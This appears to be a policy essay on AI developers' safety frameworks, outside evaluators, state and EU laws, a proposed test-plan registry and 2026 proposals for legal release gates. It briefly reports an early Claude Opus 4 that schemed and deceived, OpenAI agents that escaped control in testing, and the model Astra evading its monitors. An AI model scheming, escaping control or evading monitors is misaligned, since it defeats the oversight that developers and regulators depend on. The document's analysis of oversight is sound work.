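The sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. Eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, still hadn't published one in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the three, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

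Developers that published a framework kept their Seoul promise to publish one, but the more important promise was to hold back models that are too dangerous. Nobody has managed to score developers on that second promise. Stelling and colleagues graded the wording of the 12 frameworks and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them.

The AI Safety Index grades companies on more than whether they kept to their published procedures. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Some of the evidence concerns conduct, such as how models perform on safety benchmarks, but much of the rest concerns what companies publish and how they organise themselves. The reviewers also criticised companies for weakening their promises to pause, which is a change of policy rather than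 a breach.

All nine companies did better on sharing information than on preparing for existential risks. Grades for sharing information ran from B+ to D-, while the best grade for preparing for existential risks was D+. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven reviewers is the president of Encode. Encode's lawyer criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. A panel with different views might have given higher grades, though that doesn't make these grades wrong.

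### Which promises companies keep

The evidence supports only a rough ranking of which commitments companies keep most reliably. They seem most reliable about publishing information that also helps sell their products. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Companies have been less reliable about publishing on time.

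Anthropic and OpenAI have a fairly good record of adding protections against misuse once they treat a model as having reached a threshold. They did so for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, though this doesn't show whether the protections were strong enough. The record is worse for controls on models that companies use or test internally. Those controls protect against dangers that customers don't see, and they slow down the companies' own researchers.

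This ranking could easily be wrong, because some breaches are much easier to notice than others. Suppose companies miss ten reporting deadlines and ten testing requirements in a year, and outsiders notice nine of the missed deadlines but only two of the testing breaches. The public record would then make companies look less reliable about deadlines than about testing, although they were equally unreliable about both.

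These cases came to light in ways that fit that pattern. Outsiders could tell from the dates that Google's and xAI's documents were late. The Midas Project based its complaints against OpenAI on a comparison of the company's frameworks with its system cards. But outsiders learned about the rushed testing of GPT-4o only because people familiar with it spoke to a journalist, and about Anthropic's four shortfalls only because Anthropic published them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI itself learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face.

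Official investigators became involved late, but they have already obtained information that no scorecard contained. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

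## Who else can hold a developer to its criteria?

California's attorney general demanded records from OpenAI only after the company's agents had escaped. To hold a developer to its criteria before a release, an outsider would need to see the plan before testing, see the results before launch, and have the power to stop the release. Few bodies come close to meeting all three conditions. The table ranks the checks roughly from weakest to strongest, based on both formal power and independence from the company.

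| Check | Sees the plan before testing? | Sees the results? | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No |
| British and American government institutes | If the developer agrees | Their own, and whatever the developer shares | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | If the company briefs it | Through regular briefings | In one narrow case, or through the directors it elects |
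| Company boards | If they ask | If they ask | Yes |
| State attorneys general | Only the published framework | By subpoena, usually afterwards | Only by going to court |
| European Union's AI Office | The framework, but not necessarily each test plan | In a report due around launch | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Evaluators whom the developer invites

METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey and estimated that AI progress had sped up 1.97-fold. In both cases it relied on documents that Anthropic chose to share, and the models were already in use. An evaluator in this position can embarrass the developer, but it has no way to delay the developer.

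Outside testers have occasionally examined a model early enough that their findings could affect its release. In 2025, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. It advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, said it had largely fixed the underlying problem, and released a later version. We can't tell how much Apollo's advice changed, since Anthropic was still training the model and might never have released the early version anyway.

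A developer can also choose an evaluator that it expects to be lenient. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law under which each large developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. According to The Decoder, a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies would prevent "evaluator shopping". The Gujarat experiment on pollution audits supports assigning evaluators, though the researchers also changed who paid the auditors.

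### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Unlike private evaluators, they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, and developers have less influence over their income.

Testing by government AI institutes has improved safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses while testing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that some of these led to fixes. But the institutes depend on the developer for access, and Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after members of the public were using it.

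OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. An institute that tested every model early would see the results in time to act on them, but it would still need the legal power to do so.

### Boards and Anthropic's trust

A board can stop a launch without going to court. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's thresholds allowed it. That gives the committee more power than any outside evaluator has. There is no public record of the committee stopping a model.

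Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. It can veto Risk Reports that rely on rivals posing similar risks, but otherwise it acts mainly through the directors it elects. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly, which makes trustees less likely to hear about a problem too late.

Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they gain less from a launch than executives do. But Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust's power can be amended, and that the founders control a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except board elections. Nobody has yet tested this arrangement under pressure, as the trust would if it blocked a very profitable model.

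### What the law requires

Three American states and the European Union have made parts of these voluntary frameworks legally binding. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's approach in SB 53 is to trust companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, but require them to disclose evidence that officials can check. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

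| Regime | Who sets the thresholds? | Must the developer follow its published policy? | May it change the policy? | Main enforcement | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Yes | Yes, with public reasons within 30 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Yes | Yes, on similar terms | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | From 1 January 2027 |
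| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Yes | Yes | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, but they must be measurable | Yes, if it signed the code | Yes, with reasons given to the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

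None of these regimes sets a capability threshold of its own, so a developer in any of the three states can write a lenient framework and obey it. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban and followed California's approach.

California gives a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons, so a developer could loosen a criterion, launch a model and explain the change four weeks later. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement about it. A court might decide that a developer must follow the old text until it publishes the new one, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

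The state fines are also small compared with the value of a launch. In the earlier example, launching on time was worth $300 million to a developer, so a single $1 million fine would not change its decision even if the fine were certain. The EU's limit of 3% of yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, and the maximum fine would deter the launch if the chance of paying it exceeded 20%. State officials have legal options besides these fines, and California is already suing OpenAI under broader laws that allow a court to order changes.

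Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, which could show whether a company follows its rules. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the law the first in any state to require such audits. But Anthropic launched seven main models between February and November 2026, so a yearly auditor would examine most launches long after they happened. The audit could still make the company more careful next time.

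The EU comes closest to legal control over releases. Developers that sign its code of practice promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the developer makes the first judgment and doesn't need the Commission's approval before launch. Signing is voluntary, though a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

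### How enforcement can reward vagueness

Suppose one developer promises that fewer than 1% of attacks will get past its safeguards, while another promises only "appropriate" safeguards. Both then measure a failure rate of 1.5%. The first has broken its published policy and may owe a fine, while the second has probably done nothing unlawful, although its customers are no safer. The first developer therefore has a legal reason to remove the number from its policy.

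It is hard to tell whether this has happened. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues criticised for vague wording predate the first of these laws, so enforcement can't explain much of the vagueness. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons and had been discussing the change for a year. OpenAI wrote a separate document for its legal duties and describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company could use such a division to prevent regulators from enforcing its most demanding promises, though OpenAI hasn't said that this was its purpose.

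Regulators can reduce the incentive by requiring a minimum amount of detail. The EU code already requires some detail, since signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks must include. The state could require a measure, a limit and a planned response for each threshold, so that deleting the number would itself be a violation. It could also be more lenient with developers that promptly report a missed target than with those that hide one.

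### Lodging the plan with an outsider

A registry could make precise promises easier to check. Imagine a developer with 20 tests for dangerous abilities. It might work like this:

1. Six weeks before testing, the developer lodges its plan with an outside body. The plan gives the questions, the number of attempts, the computing power for each, the limit on each score, and what the company will do if the model reaches it.
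2. The registry publishes what is safe to publish. For the rest, it publishes a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. Outside reviewers comment on the tests and limits while the developer can still improve them, as they do with registered reports.
4. The developer runs the tests and logs every deviation with a date and a reason, including repeated runs and discarded questions.
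5. An independent evaluator repeats four tests chosen at random, plus any whose result was close to the limit.
6. Before launch, the developer publishes its results beside the plan. If the model reached a limit, it carries out the planned response or states publicly that it hasn't.

In the earlier example, the plan cuts an unsafe model's chance of passing from 67% to 20% by preventing the developer from choosing among versions of a test. If the model must also pass the evaluator's version, and the two results are independent, the chance falls to 4%. A safe model's chance of passing also falls, from 90% to 81%. If half of all models are unsafe, about 5% of those that pass both tests would be unsafe, compared with 18% if only the developer's test were required.

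Random checks are less likely to catch a single false report than several. If an evaluator repeats four of 20 tests chosen at random, it has a 20% chance of picking the one test a developer misreported, and a 51% chance of picking at least one if the developer misreported three. The evaluator should therefore always repeat tests whose results are close to the release threshold, because the developer has most reason to adjust those.

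Better detection also makes a promise easier to keep when a rival launches. In the earlier example, the rival's launch raised the value of going ahead on time to $600 million and cut the cost of exposure to $700 million. If the registry raised the chance of detection to 90%, the expected penalty would be $630 million, just enough to keep the developer to its promise. If exposure cost less than $600 million, even certain detection would not be enough, and someone other than the registry would have to raise that cost.

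It would also do little about a loose limit, since the reviewers could object to the limit but not reject it. Their objections would at least come before the launch, and a public record of limits over several years would show whether a company kept raising them just before its models would have exceeded them.

When parts of a plan are secret, the fingerprint proves that the developer didn't change the plan, but outsiders can't judge whether it was any good. Somebody with clearance has to read those parts, which is a good reason to involve the government institutes. Early registration could also reveal a launch date to competitors, so the registry might keep entries sealed until release. It would then have to publish plans for abandoned models after a fixed period, or a developer could hide the tests that went badly.

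Existing proposals cover parts of this design. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests, including how they elicited the model's abilities and how they interpreted the score. A good report lets outsiders judge a test after the fact, but the report would be much harder to manipulate if an outsider already had the test plan.

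### Safety cases instead of fixed limits

A registered limit is only as good as the test behind it, and tests of AI models become obsolete quickly. A safety case starts with a claim, such as that staff can use the model for coding without it causing severe harm. It then breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so the decision doesn't depend on a single test.

Stelling and colleagues describe the three usual kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A fixed limit on a test score supports only the first. As models become more capable, that argument no longer holds and developers have to rely on the other two, for which no simple score exists.

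Unlike a limit, a long safety case can persuade readers even though it needs many things to be true at once. If a case depends on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is about 77% (0.95^5). When a developer accepts its own safety case, the case is only a longer statement of the developer's judgment, whereas in industries such as nuclear power, a regulator can reject an operator's case.

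OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody can fully predict. Its September 2026 guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigating incidents in which models misbehave.

A developer could combine the two approaches by adding to its registered plan the results that would defeat each part of its safety case.

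### From company promises to shared gates

By the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading companies were asking for outside checks on their releases. In June, Dario Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model failed high safety standards. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted independent testing and a US-led body. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have.

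The proposals were least specific about the details a release gate most needs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or who would assess the models. In September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

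On 30 November, Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei's would put five duties into law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises four of them:

- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models and could block a release or a training run.
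- Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- A qualified agency would stop models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

The fifth is a waiting period before a developer can use a much more capable model to build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own trial rule is 14 days. Parekh's earlier *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) also points out this gap. Anthropic calls its voluntary steps experiments, so they don't bind the company in future, and neither does its six-week training delay.

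This plan would give an agency the missing power to refuse. Parekh compares it to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a model before it was finished. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. These two provisions would leave the courts as a second check if the agency set its thresholds too loosely.

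Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the first check to be whether people can monitor a model well enough. That is a sensible first check, since OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

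To judge when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Developers can measure perplexity easily during training, and it is less open to dispute than a staff survey. But it is a poor measure of danger, because two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in their ability to hack. Reviewers could use it to decide when to examine a model, but they would need other evidence to reach a conclusion.

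OpenAI does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. Parekh notes that it also does not name an enforcer. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a way of saying "there are no limits". This is too harsh if other companies agree on numbers, because a common rule would reduce what each one loses by waiting. But without numbers or an enforcer, each company would still decide for itself whether it had passed.

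Congress may take up these ideas in 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders support legislation. Any bill would probably still need the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

### Would legal gates protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He argued that big developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that build many small custom models can't.

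This suspicion has some basis, since a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that Trump is wrong to reject regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

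Sacks's example of small custom models is less convincing, because Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier. The companies most at risk are the few trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would have to pay the full cost before they had the revenue to cover it. Exempting them would also be risky, since safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

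The five duties would also affect competition in different ways. Testing and resident evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company earns, so they favour large firms. A waiting period that applies only to models much more capable than earlier ones mostly slows the leader and gives its rivals time to catch up. A capability threshold could favour incumbents if it exempted models already on sale, since a newcomer would have to pass a test that its established competitors had never taken. Congress could avoid the worst of these effects by funding the tests through a levy on revenue and applying the same thresholds to models already on the market.
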